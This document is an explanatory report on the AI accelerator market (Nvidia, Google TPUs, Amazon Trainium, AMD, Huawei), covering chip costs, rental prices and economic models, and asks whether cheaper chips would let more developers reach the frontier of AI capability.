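# Would a more competitive AI chip market widen or narrow frontier AI development?

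## AI accelerators, who sells them, and what a wider frontier would mean

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia, an American company, sells most of the world's accelerators, and its chips have dominated the training of the most capable models. It now has serious rivals. Google and Amazon design accelerators for their own data centers, the American chip company AMD sells to the same customers as Nvidia, and Huawei supplies Chinese developers whom US export controls cut off from the best American chips. Cheaper and more varied chips might let more companies and countries join the frontier developers, the organizations that train models at or near the highest current capability. Or the gains might go to the few firms that buy the most chips and to cloud companies that design their own.

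### What an accelerator does

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training or using one consists almost entirely of multiplying big tables of numbers. An ordinary processor does a modest number of multiplications at a time, while an accelerator has thousands of small arithmetic units that do them in parallel. Nvidia still calls its accelerators GPUs, for graphics processing units, because drawing a picture on a screen uses much the same arithmetic. Google calls its own TPUs, for tensor processing units.

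Training means adjusting a model's parameters until it performs well. It starts with pretraining, the longest single run, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of data, mostly text. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software adjusts it according to how well the attempts score. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. "Compute" means the computing power needed for all this work, and also the total amount used in one training run.

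A frontier training run needs many chips because it involves so much arithmetic. The largest runs have already passed 10^26 operations. The H100, Nvidia's main accelerator of 2023 and 2024, does at most about 2 × 10^15 simple operations a second, so one H100 would need nearly 1,600 years to do 10^26. A hundred thousand would need about six days at full speed, but several weeks in practice, because no run keeps its chips fully busy.

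Those chips must work together. A model with a trillion parameters fills a thousand gigabytes at one byte per parameter, and the B200, a successor to the H100, has 192 gigabytes of memory. One copy of the model therefore needs at least six chips, and training needs several times more memory to hold intermediate results. Developers split the model across many chips and run many copies on different data. The chips must exchange results at each step before starting the next, so a slow network leaves expensive hardware idle. This is why Nvidia sells racks of 72 GPUs wired to work almost as one machine, and why a training site links many of these racks.

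Epoch AI, a research group that estimates trends in AI computing, puts about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 accelerators at two data center sites by the end of 2025, both for the developer Anthropic. According to its *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Analysts add up different chips in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, make about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit compares only peak speeds, but memory, networks and software also affect a chip's useful performance, so two sites with the same total can differ a good deal in what they can train.

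### From the design to the renter

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the cost of one chip. Nvidia designs the B200 and writes its software but does not manufacture it. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, fabricates the logic, the part that does the arithmetic. Each B200 has two large pieces of logic, cut from silicon wafers that cost about $17,000 each. Epoch AI assumes that around 60% of the pieces work. The pair costs about $900.

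Memory costs far more, at about $2,900 for the B200's 192 gigabytes. This is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips that designers place right beside the processor so that its arithmetic units don't sit idle waiting for data. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in one unit through an advanced packaging process called CoWoS, which adds $1,100. When a package fails its test, the logic and memory inside it are lost. Epoch estimates that this waste adds about $1,000 to the cost of each good chip, with a range of $420 to $1,700. Power parts, assembly and testing account for the remaining $500 or so. Because few firms supply the memory and packaging, a shortage of either delays every chip designer at once.

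Nvidia reportedly sells the B200 for $30,000 to $40,000, at an estimated gross margin (the share of the price left after production costs) of around 80%. The estimate omits research, software and networking, but these don't use up much of the margin. For the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, a gross margin of 74.8% across all its products, and operating expenses, including research, of $9.2 billion. About two thirds of revenue was operating profit.

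Chips are installed in servers, which go into racks in a building with its own power and cooling. The investment firm Bernstein, whose analysis Investing.com reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), estimated that a 72-GPU rack in a finished data center costs $5.9 million, with $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure. At $35,000 each, the 72 chips account for about $2.5 million of the total, and making them costs less than half a million. Nvidia's gross profit on the chips is then roughly $2 million, a third of the total. That is probably high, since the biggest buyers get discounts and Nvidia seems to earn less on whole racks than on bare chips.

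This share limits how much cheaper chips can save. If a rival made the same chip for $6,400 and accepted a 50% margin, it would charge $12,800, and the installed rack would cost a little over a quarter less. Even if the rival sold the chip at production cost, the rack would cost only about a third less. Epoch AI's Amelia Michael and Ben Cottier estimated in May 2026 that a one-gigawatt AI data center, which is now large but not extraordinary, costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Without any of Nvidia's profit on the chips, the upfront cost would still be about $25 billion.

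Many developers rent chips instead of buying them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and get the rest from cloud companies. In mid-October 2026, completed deals for an H100 averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). For the B200, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave an implied price of $9.52 an hour on November 28.

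At $2.74 an hour, the lowest of these figures, an H100 rented every hour of the year would bring in $24,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company took $100 billion for four million chips of that generation, or $25,000 each. Four years after the H100 went on sale, a fully booked one still brings in nearly its original price in a year, though the owner has to pay for the server, building and electricity out of that. Rents like these depend more on scarcity than on the cost of making a chip. Lower chip prices reach renters only if cloud companies have enough spare capacity to compete for customers.

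### Who makes accelerators and who can get them

A merchant chip is one that its maker sells to any buyer. A custom chip is one that a large user designs or commissions for its own needs, even if the user later rents or sells it to others. Most custom chips belong to hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centers. In the United States, these are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The table shows the market in late 2026, except for its shipment figures, which come from Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* and cover the last quarter of 2025.

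| Company | Accelerator | Who can get it | Shipments, Q4 2025 (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs | Any buyer, within US export rules | 2.96 million |
| Google | TPU | Google itself, renters on Google Cloud, and now some buyers of whole systems | 976,000 |
| AMD | Instinct GPUs | Any buyer, within US export rules | 226,000 |
| Amazon | Trainium | Amazon itself and renters on its cloud, AWS; buyers from late 2027 | 221,000 |
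| Huawei | Ascend | Almost entirely Chinese customers | 132,000 |
| Microsoft | Maia | Mainly Microsoft | no figure |
| Meta | MTIA | Meta | no figure |
| Cerebras | Chips for very fast responses | Outside customers, among them OpenAI | no figure |
| Broadcom | None of its own; co-designs the TPU and MTIA | The companies that commission the designs | part of Google's figure |

Nvidia's 2.96 million was about 65% of the total for the five companies with figures. Merchant chipmakers sell to any buyer, but a few large customers account for most of their sales. Of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data center revenue in the quarter to October 2026, $60.1 billion came from hyperscalers, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The remaining $47.5 billion, from smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses, had nearly tripled in a year, so Nvidia's buyers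 are becoming more varied. AMD relied on even fewer customers, and Epoch AI attributes most of its 2024 accelerator sales to Meta and Microsoft.

Google sets the overall design of its TPU, and Broadcom, an American chip company, turns that design into a physical layout and places the orders with TSMC. Until recently, outside customers could only rent TPUs. Haranas (2026) reported in October, in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, that Google now installs TPU systems in customers' own data centers and offers them through other providers, including Oracle. Google says it has more than 100 significant TPU customers. The latest TPU generation has two versions, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference.

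Amazon is on the same path, about a year behind. It designs Trainium at Annapurna Labs, a chip company it bought, with help from outside design firms, and Anthropic has been by far the largest outside user. Chen (2026) reported in August, in *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*, that the yearly revenue of Amazon's chip business had passed US$25 billion and was growing at triple-digit percentages. Direct sales will start in late 2027, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026), so Trainium, like the TPU, is turning from a custom chip partly into a merchant one.

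The other custom chip programs have focused more on internal use. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips, but Epoch AI thinks most are older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power, and Meta has no cloud business to rent them out through. Microsoft has a cloud business, but little is public about its Maia chips. Huawei sells chips to other companies in China but very few elsewhere. Epoch estimates that Huawei produced about 530,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, while all the chip designers Epoch tracks sold more than ten million in total.

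### Three things "more competition" can mean

The change most people have in mind is lower prices. A believable threat to leave may be enough to make Nvidia charge less, even if few customers go. There is little sign of this so far. Nvidia's gross margin rose from 73.4% to 74.8% in the year to October 2026, while Google's and Amazon's chip businesses were growing fast. Nvidia expects 71 to 72% for the following quarter, which is still very high for a hardware maker.

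Competition can also mean more suppliers. A developer who can use several kinds of chip can switch to another when one sells out, and is less exposed to one company's decisions about which customers to serve first. This can happen without prices falling, because when buyers want more chips than all the suppliers together can make, an additional supplier sells everything it produces at close to the going rate.

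Some large users design their own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays Broadcom about $12,000 for a seventh-generation TPU that costs about $5,000 to make. Nvidia's B200, which has roughly the same speed on paper and the same amount of memory, sells for $30,000 to $40,000. Amazon's Trainium2, a weaker chip, costs Amazon about $4,000. The true savings are smaller than these gaps because Google and Amazon also pay their own engineers to design the chips and write the software. That expense is manageable when spread over a million chips but prohibitive when spread over five thousand, so only very large users can design their own. Everyone else saves money only to the extent that the chip's owner chooses, or is forced, to rent or sell it for less than Nvidia's price.

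### Four ways to measure the frontier

"Wider", like "competition", can mean several things. The most direct measure is the number of frontier developers. Another is the gap between them, in months or in test results. Five developers within three months of each other make a wider frontier than five with one two years ahead of the rest. Governments tend to care about the number of countries that have a frontier developer, which could stay at two even if many more American companies joined. A fourth measure is the number of firms that control the compute, which are often not the firms that train the models. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had access to fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 20 million that chipmakers had sold by then.

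The frontier can widen by the number of developers while it narrows by ownership of compute. Amazon's million Trainium2 chips helped widen it by the first measure, because they let Anthropic, which owns almost no data centers, train alongside Google, which owns many. But Amazon owns those chips, and the frontier narrowed by the second measure. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% to 71% between early 2024 and the end of 2025. A developer in Anthropic's position can train at the highest level for as long as a company like Amazon keeps renting it chips.

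## The case that cheaper chips let more developers reach the frontier

A developer that depends on a cloud company to rent it chips for training has little bargaining power. Most people who expect competition to widen the frontier start from this weakness. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes the competition-policy case. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run about two thirds of the world's cloud computing. They use their own data centers at cost, while startups that compete with their AI models pay a margin on the same machines. A startup that can't pay has to trade something else. In January 2023 OpenAI took $10 billion in cash and cloud credits from Microsoft. In return it made Microsoft its only cloud provider, let it use OpenAI's models in Microsoft products, and promised it 75% of profits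 until Microsoft had recovered its investment.

Corrigan argues that more rivalry among cloud companies would lower the cost of compute and free startups from such deals. He suggests rules that make it easier to move between clouds, and mentions a government-run cloud as another option. His main precedent is a 1956 antitrust settlement that made the telephone monopoly AT&T license more than 7,800 patents for free. Economists later found that follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15%, much of it from small and medium-sized companies. Corrigan deliberately leaves out the chip market, but the same reasoning applies easily to a chip seller with a gross margin of about 75%.

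Some advocates of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, go further. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, writes that pretraining at scale "is not a durable competitive moat". Grogan's main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that matched OpenAI's o1 in January 2025 at a reported training cost of under $6 million. This is weak evidence about the effect of cheaper chips, because DeepSeek saved money mainly by needing less compute, with a design that uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters at a time.

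Nvidia's challengers say their hardware is ready, though they have an obvious interest in saying so. In *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025), researchers from AMD, IBM and the startup Zyphra call AMD's system "mature and optimized enough for competitive large-scale pretraining". A month earlier, IBM (2025) had announced that it would rent Zyphra a large cluster of AMD chips.

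### Price, rationing and sellers in need of customers

Competition could help most simply by lowering prices. If a rival chip sold at a 50% margin cut the cost of an installed rack by a little over a quarter, the same budget would buy about 37% more compute. Developers who rent chips would get that saving only if cloud companies competed too.

When buyers want more chips than a seller can deliver at its current price, the seller has to choose whom to serve first, and large repeat customers are the natural choice. A new lab or a university may wait a year for chips it can afford. A second seller gives it somewhere else to buy, but this widens access only if that seller adds to the world's supply of chips instead of taking memory and packaging that Nvidia would have used.

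A challenger like AMD also has a reason to create customers, because it needs buyers who will prove that its chips work, while Nvidia can do without an unknown lab's order. In June 2026 AMD and the investment firm Magnetar led a $350 million funding round for TensorWave, a cloud company built on AMD chips (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave raises $350M as AMD funds its Nvidia rival*). Clouds like this could bring AMD chips to developers too small to buy their own. But five months later TensorWave agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD capacity over six years (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, that much capacity costs about $17 billion, roughly fifty times what TensorWave raised in June. A small cloud probably can't borrow that much without a customer as big as OpenAI. Chip sellers have also funded OpenAI directly, so this kind of help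 doesn't go only to newcomers.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of cheaper training. A developer invests *i* dollars in a training run. Hardware price performance, *f_h*, turns the dollars into a compute budget of *b* operations, so *b = f_h(i)*. Algorithmic efficiency, *f_a*, turns the operations into performance, so *p = f_a(b)*. Together these give *p = f_a(f_h(i))*, or *p = f_c(i)*, where *f_c* is compute efficiency. Cheaper chips raise *f_h* and better algorithms raise *f_a*. Either change raises *f_c*, so the same money buys a better model.

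Performance here means something measurable, such as how well an AI model predicts text. A capability is something the AI model can do in the world, like write working software, and is assumed to appear once performance passes some threshold.

The rise in *f_c* has two consequences, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect and the performance effect. The access effect is that reaching any given level of performance takes less investment, so more developers can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that any given investment, including the biggest spender's, buys more performance than before.

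An example with made-up budgets shows how the two work together. Three developers spend $1 billion, $100 million and $10 million on a training run each year. Capability X takes 10^27 operations with today's algorithms, and a dollar buys 5 × 10^17, roughly what training has cost in recent years. Compute efficiency then triples every year. That is slightly slower than the combined rate of two trends that Pilz and colleagues cite, in which the price performance of chips doubled about every two years and the compute needed for a fixed result in image recognition halved every nine months. The table shows how many times over each budget could pay for X, counting better algorithms as extra compute.

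| Year | $1 billion | $100 million | $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 0.45 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 1.35 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 40.5 | 4.05 | 0.405 |
| 5 | 121.5 | 12.15 | 1.215 |

The largest spender reaches X during the first year, the middle one during the third and the smallest during the fifth. So within five years, X goes from out of everyone's reach to affordable on a hundredth of the leader's budget. But the leader can buy ten times as much compute as the middle developer, so it stays about 25 months ahead. When the middle developer gets X, the leader may already have capabilities that nobody else can train. The model predicts that more developers will gain older capabilities, but it gives no reason to expect more developers at the frontier.

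In this model, competition among chipmakers would raise *f_h* once. The 37% gain from a cheaper rack equals about three and a half months of progress at this pace, so everyone would reach X that much sooner and the 25-month lag would stay the same.

Supporters of the widening view can fairly answer that the jump would not be equal. Google and Amazon already get chips for far less than Nvidia charges, so a lower Nvidia price would mostly help their rivals. If only the $100 million developer got the 37%, its lag would shrink from about 25 months to a little under 22. A discount this size would let a newcomer catch up with the leader only if it could already spend nearly three quarters as much. Very few organizations can spend that much, but chip prices could determine whether those few stay at the frontier.

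Real budgets also grow, and Pilz and colleagues note that the largest spenders have raised theirs much faster than anyone else, which lengthens the lag before others catch up. The lag matters less for tasks where performance has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so more compute gains the leader almost nothing and everyone else catches up. General-purpose AI has not reached such a ceiling.

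### More sellers of models

The most direct evidence that the field has widened comes from the market for model access, which developers sell by the token (a word or piece of a word). In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) measured concentration in this market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the sellers' percentage shares. The index is 10,000 for a monopoly and 1,000 for ten equal sellers. It fell from 4,558 in the first quarter of 2023 to 2,086 in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%, while DeepSeek's rose from nothing to 13% in 18 months. The four largest sellers still had a combined share of 81%, down from about 95%.

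Du collected the prices of 318 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use models from many companies, and added 62 older price records and Epoch AI's data on training. None of this includes sales volumes, so the market shares are proxies, and Du doesn't explain how to derive them. Du also calls the 2026 market "moderately concentrated", using 2,500 as the cutoff for high concentration. US merger guidelines lowered that cutoff to 1,800 in 2023, so the market is still highly concentrated by the current standard.

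Du attributes essentially none of the fall in the cost of running models to GPU hardware (−0.9%), and all of it to software, model design and anything else the other inputs don't explain. This split is crude, but if it is roughly right, cheaper chips did not bring in the new sellers.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) analyzed usage data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud, though some of them work for Microsoft or Amazon. They counted 43 model creators at the start of 2025 and 85 by December. The number of companies that run models for paying users rose from 27 to 90. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in the year.

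Most of the new creators, however, released open-weight models, and some only modified another company's model. The number of creators with closed models, which include most frontier developers, stayed about the same. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, yet their share of usage stayed below 30%. So new developers did enter the market, but mostly below the frontier.

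### Small developers on other chips

Several developers outside the largest companies have trained good models on chips that Nvidia didn't make, though at a small scale. We would expect some to have done so by now if competition among chipmakers lets more developers reach the frontier.

Zyphra is the clearest case. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that has 8.4 billion parameters but uses only 0.76 billion for each token. Zyphra did the pretraining and most of the later training on AMD's MI300X chips. The model matches or beats a 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 on several hard mathematics and coding tests, which is impressive for its size.

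The training run was also small. Zyphra used nearly 14 trillion tokens of text before reinforcement learning. At six operations per active parameter per token, a standard rule of thumb, that is about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the 10^26 that the largest runs have passed. Washbourne and colleagues write that validating AMD's system for much larger models "remains future work". Zyphra has also pretrained a 74-billion-parameter model on the same type of chip, but full-scale reinforcement learning on AMD chips was still under way when it released a preview of that model.

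Essential AI, a startup co-founded by a co-inventor of the transformer (the design behind most current AI models), trained its Rnj-1 model on 8.7 trillion tokens with a mix of TPUs and AMD chips, Aigazine reports. Rnj-1 has eight billion parameters. It scored 20.8 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while a Chinese model of the same size scored 4.5 in Essential AI's own testing, according to The Decoder (*Transformer co-creator Vaswani unveils high-performance Rnj-1 coding model*). If Rnj-1 uses all its parameters for every token, the run took about 4 × 10^23 operations, which is several times Zyphra's total but less than 1/200 of 10^26.

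Universities have benefited too. Stanford's open Marin project relies heavily on "preemptible" TPUs, which Google can take back when it needs them, according to Google's *Stanford's Marin foundation model*. A chip owner with idle machines has a reason to offer them to small users on such terms.

Chipmakers have also trained models themselves. AMD's *Introducing Instella-MoE* presents a 16-billion-parameter model that AMD trained on its own chips. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026), Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues at Intel trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 4 trillion tokens with 3,072 Intel GPU tiles (sections of a GPU package). They also trained a 220-billion-parameter model on only 100 billion tokens, enough to test the machine but far too few to finish training. These projects show that the hardware works, but they provide little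 evidence of whether an independent developer would choose it.

### Is last year's frontier good enough?

None of these developers is at the frontier, and the model of Pilz and colleagues suggests that cheaper chips alone won't get them there. A developer that matches last year's best model this year is still behind the frontier.

Supporters of the widening view can reply that most users don't need the frontier. Demirer and colleagues ranked usage by the test scores of the models that customers chose, and even at the 90th percentile the scores were well below the best available. Programmers mostly choose models close to the top, but people who use AI for translation or role-play choose much weaker ones. The price of models as good as the best of 2023 has fallen about a thousandfold. A hospital that wants records summarized, or a government that wants a model in its own language, needs a trusted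 developer that can reach a fixed level of quality, and cheaper compute helps developers do that.

The same reasoning applies to some dangers. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the risk depends on how many people can obtain such a model, and it remains even if a leading developer has a better one. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first at the largest developers and spread as training gets cheaper. They hope the leaders will use their stronger models for defense, for example to find software flaws before attackers do, but they doubt this would work as well in biology. Some specialized models need so little compute that chip prices hardly matter. Pilz and colleagues put the training of AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, at 10^20 operations, which would cost about $200 at the price in the example above.

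A fixed level of model quality is worth much less to customers who use the model to compete against others. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a small advantage can bring most of the reward in algorithmic trading or a lawsuit. A developer that wants those customers needs a model at least as good as the leader's, which cheaper access to last year's frontier won't provide.

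## The case that cheaper chips raise what the frontier costs

When chips get cheaper, a developer whose customers want the best model can keep the savings or spend them on a larger training run, but keeping them is risky while rivals train larger models. On this view, training runs grow until they cost as much as before, perhaps more, and a newcomer has to spend that much to match them. Cheaper chips would still make last year's capabilities more widely available, as the access effect predicts, but they would not make the frontier cheaper to reach.

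### Costs that firms drive up themselves

A sunk cost is money that a firm has to spend before it can sell anything and can't recover if it leaves the market. In some industries technology fixes the amount, for example at the price of the smallest efficient factory. In others firms choose how much to spend, because customers pay more for a product with more research or advertising behind it. Economists call these sunk costs endogenous. John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (2007, first published in 1991) builds a theory of market structure on this distinction and tests it on twenty food and drink markets in six countries.

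*The Biotechnology Sector* (Sheldon, 2008) models firms that each pay a fixed sunk cost ε to enter a market, then compete by choosing how much to produce. If customers spend S in total on identical products, each of N firms earns S/N² before its sunk cost. New firms enter until that falls to ε, so N = √(S/ε). Cutting the sunk cost to a quarter therefore doubles the number of firms, which is the effect that people who expect cheaper chips to widen the frontier have in mind.

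Now let firms buy quality too. Reaching quality *u* costs an extra (a/γ)(u^γ − 1), where *a* is the price of a unit of research and γ, which is greater than 1, measures how quickly returns diminish. In a larger market a firm gains more by being better than its rivals, so all of them spend more on research and the sunk cost rises along with the market. If T is the total that each firm sinks, the number of firms satisfies

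N + 1/N − 2 = (γ/2) × [1 − (ε − a/γ)/T]

As the market grows, so does T, which shrinks the fraction towards zero and leaves N dependent on γ alone. At γ = 2 there is room for only two or three firms, however large the market. Room for five requires a γ of 6.4, which means that doubling quality takes more than 80 times as much research. The price of research no longer affects N, and for an AI developer a cheaper chip is mostly a lower price of research. That price still matters in mid-sized markets. Sheldon notes that more expensive research lowers concentration at some market sizes, so cheaper research would raise it.

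The theory has held up fairly well outside food and drink. In *Innovation and Market Structure*, Marín and Siotis found strong support for it in the chemical industry, where firms compete through research. In *Does Sutton apply to supermarkets?*, Ellickson divided nearly all of the United States into 51 regional markets and found that four to six firms take most of the sales in each, whatever its size. Larger markets have more firms, but the additional ones are fringe firms with low-quality stores. The market for AI models looks similar so far, since most developers that entered in 2025 did so below the frontier.

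Heavy research spending does not always lead to a few large firms. In a later version of Sutton's theory, which Sheldon also describes, outspending rivals is profitable only if research in one line of products takes customers away from the others. Where products are poor substitutes and research on one doesn't help with another, many firms can each spend heavily and still coexist.

General-purpose AI looks like the opposite case. Korinek and Vipra (*Concentrating Intelligence*, 2024) point out that a single model can edit text, plan holidays, check computer code and give health advice, so its developer can spread the cost of training over many industries. In Du's data, a model that cost ten times as much to train sold for only about 2.7 times as much, so its developer needs many more customers to cover the cost.

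Korinek and Vipra conclude that the number of developers that "a market of a given size can support is shrinking fast". But they add that the market's size is not fixed, and that nobody knows whether costs or expected profits will rise faster. Their own evidence shows how hard this is to predict. Their first draft, in September 2023, described a market that OpenAI dominated with GPT-4. By November 2024, sixteen developers had models that outranked the original GPT-4, and xAI, founded in March 2023, had reached the top three in 17 months. A newcomer could reach the frontier if it had enough money, as xAI did with Elon Musk's backing. Several startups without enough money, including Inflection and Adept, had by then lost their founders or much of their staff to Microsoft and Amazon.

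### Why a lower price can raise spending

Two simple calculations show the logic. Both are illustrations, and neither estimates anything about real developers.

Suppose a trained model is worth A·C^β to its developer, where C is the compute in the training run, A is a constant and β is a number between 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, four times the compute makes the model twice as valuable. If compute costs p per unit, the developer's profit is A·C^β − pC. Profit is highest when the last unit of compute adds as much value as it costs, so βA·C^(β−1) = p. Solving for C gives C = (βA/p)^(1/(1−β)), so the developer's spending, pC, is proportional to p^(−β/(1−β)).

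The exponent is negative for every β between 0 and 1, so spending rises whenever the price falls. At β = 0.5, halving the price of compute doubles spending and quadruples the size of the run. At β = 0.2, it raises spending by only 19%. Because chips are only part of the cost of compute, halving the chip price lowers *p* by less than half. If chips are half the cost, *p* falls by a quarter and spending at β = 0.5 rises by a third.

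Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox: when a resource becomes cheaper to use, people spend more on it overall. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a simulation in which every firm responds to a price cut by moving to a model that uses more compute. That result is to be expected, because the simulation treats compute as a good substitute for other ways of getting better results. The formula above has the same weakness, because it assumes that extra compute always adds value in the same proportion.

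### A contest for a fixed prize

The second calculation needs no assumption about how much better a larger model is. The economist Gordon Tullock studied contests in which each player's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's total effort. Let *n* developers with the same costs compete for a prize V, say the profits of the leading model, and let each win in proportion to its compute. If one developer spends *x* and the others spend *X* together, it expects V·x/(x+X) − x. The best choice of *x*, when all *n* choose alike, is

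x = (n − 1)V/n²

Halving the chip price lets every developer buy twice the compute with the same money, so each developer's share of the total stays the same and nobody gains by spending less. A price cut that reached only some developers would change those shares.

Each developer has V/n² left after paying for compute. If entry costs a further F, developers enter until V/n² = F, so about √(V/F) of them take part, the same square root as in Sutton's simple case. With a prize of $100 billion and an entry cost of $4 billion, five developers enter and each spends $16 billion on compute. A sixth enters only if the entry cost falls to $2.8 billion or the prize grows to $144 billion. With the larger prize, each of the six spends $20 billion, so the frontier has one more developer and costs more to reach.

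Cheaper chips can add entrants, then, only by lowering F or raising V. F, the entry cost, covers everything a developer needs before it can compete: a research team, training software, data, and enough compute for trial runs. Korinek and Vipra note that newcomers often have to hire staff away from the leaders at a premium, and cheaper chips would not reduce that premium. Suppose, generously, that F consisted entirely of finished data center capacity, and that a rival to Nvidia cut the cost of that capacity by 27% by accepting a 50% margin. F would fall from $4 billion to $2.9 billion, still slightly too high for a sixth developer to enter. If the prize had been $110 billion, the same cut would have let in a sixth developer but not a seventh.

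Competition is also fairly mild when the chance of winning is proportional to compute. If it depends on C^1.25 instead of C, a lead counts for more, and each developer spends 1.25 times as much for a given *n*. Five developers would then spend the whole $100 billion between them, so a fifth could not make a profit however small F was. At the original entry cost, only three would enter. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the race between AI developers with a similar adjustable contest, except that the chance of winning depends on arrival dates instead of compute. At its most extreme setting, the first to arrive almost certainly wins.

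### What training has cost

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the amortized cost of the final training run for 41 models released up to the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. This cost includes energy and the value the hardware lost during the run. It grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. At that rate, the most expensive publicly announced run would pass $1 billion around the start of 2027.

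Amortized cost understates what a newcomer must raise. GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million in amortized hardware and energy, but buying the hardware would have cost $800 million. A developer that rents pays closer to the lower figure, if a cloud company will rent it that many chips at once.

Accelerators made up 44% of the amortized cost on average. The rest of the server took 29%, the network between servers 17% and energy 9%. When Cottier and colleagues also counted experiments and research staff for four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, staff accounted for 29 to 49% of the total and hardware for 47 to 64%. Since accelerators are about half of the hardware cost, they made up roughly 23 to 31% of the cost of developing these models.

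Spending on compute has probably grown relative to spending on staff since then. Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) reproduces Epoch AI's estimates that compute made up 57 to 70% of all spending in 2025 at Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Anthropic spent an estimated $6.8 billion of its $9.7 billion on compute, though that includes running models for customers.

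Growth has also sped up. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year and the compute in frontier training runs 5-fold, while chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. These figures are consistent, since 3.5 times 1.49 is about 5.2. They also imply that developers got nearly four fifths of the growth in training compute by spending more money and only about a fifth from cheaper hardware.

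The timing suggests that the discount mostly didn't cause the spending. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. Yet the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew fastest while performance per dollar was flat, rising about 6-fold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and about 2.5-fold a year since. This pattern fits the contest, in which rivalry and expected profits push spending up and chip prices matter little, better than it fits the first formula.

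### How long a price cut lasts

How much relief would a newcomer get from a chip price war? Let chips be a share *s* of the cost of a frontier run, let their price fall by a fraction *d*, and let the cost of a frontier run grow *g*-fold a year. The price cut reduces the cost to 1 − s·d of what it was, and growth takes it back to the old level after

t = ln(1/(1 − s·d)) / ln(g) years

If chips make up half of total cost, their price falls by 50%, and costs grow at the historical rate of 2.4x a year, *t* is 0.33 years, or about four months. The table adds the newer growth rate and some other cases.

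| Case | s | d | Months at g = 2.4 | Months at g = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips are half the cost, price halves | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Same price cut, with research staff and experiments counted | 0.27 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| A rival sells a B200 equivalent at a 50% margin, cost of the whole data center | 0.42 | 0.63 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| Chips are half the cost and become free | 0.5 | 1 | 9.5 | 6.6 |

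Even free chips would offset less than ten months of growth in frontier costs. That is a generous estimate, since it assumes that developers don't respond by planning larger runs.

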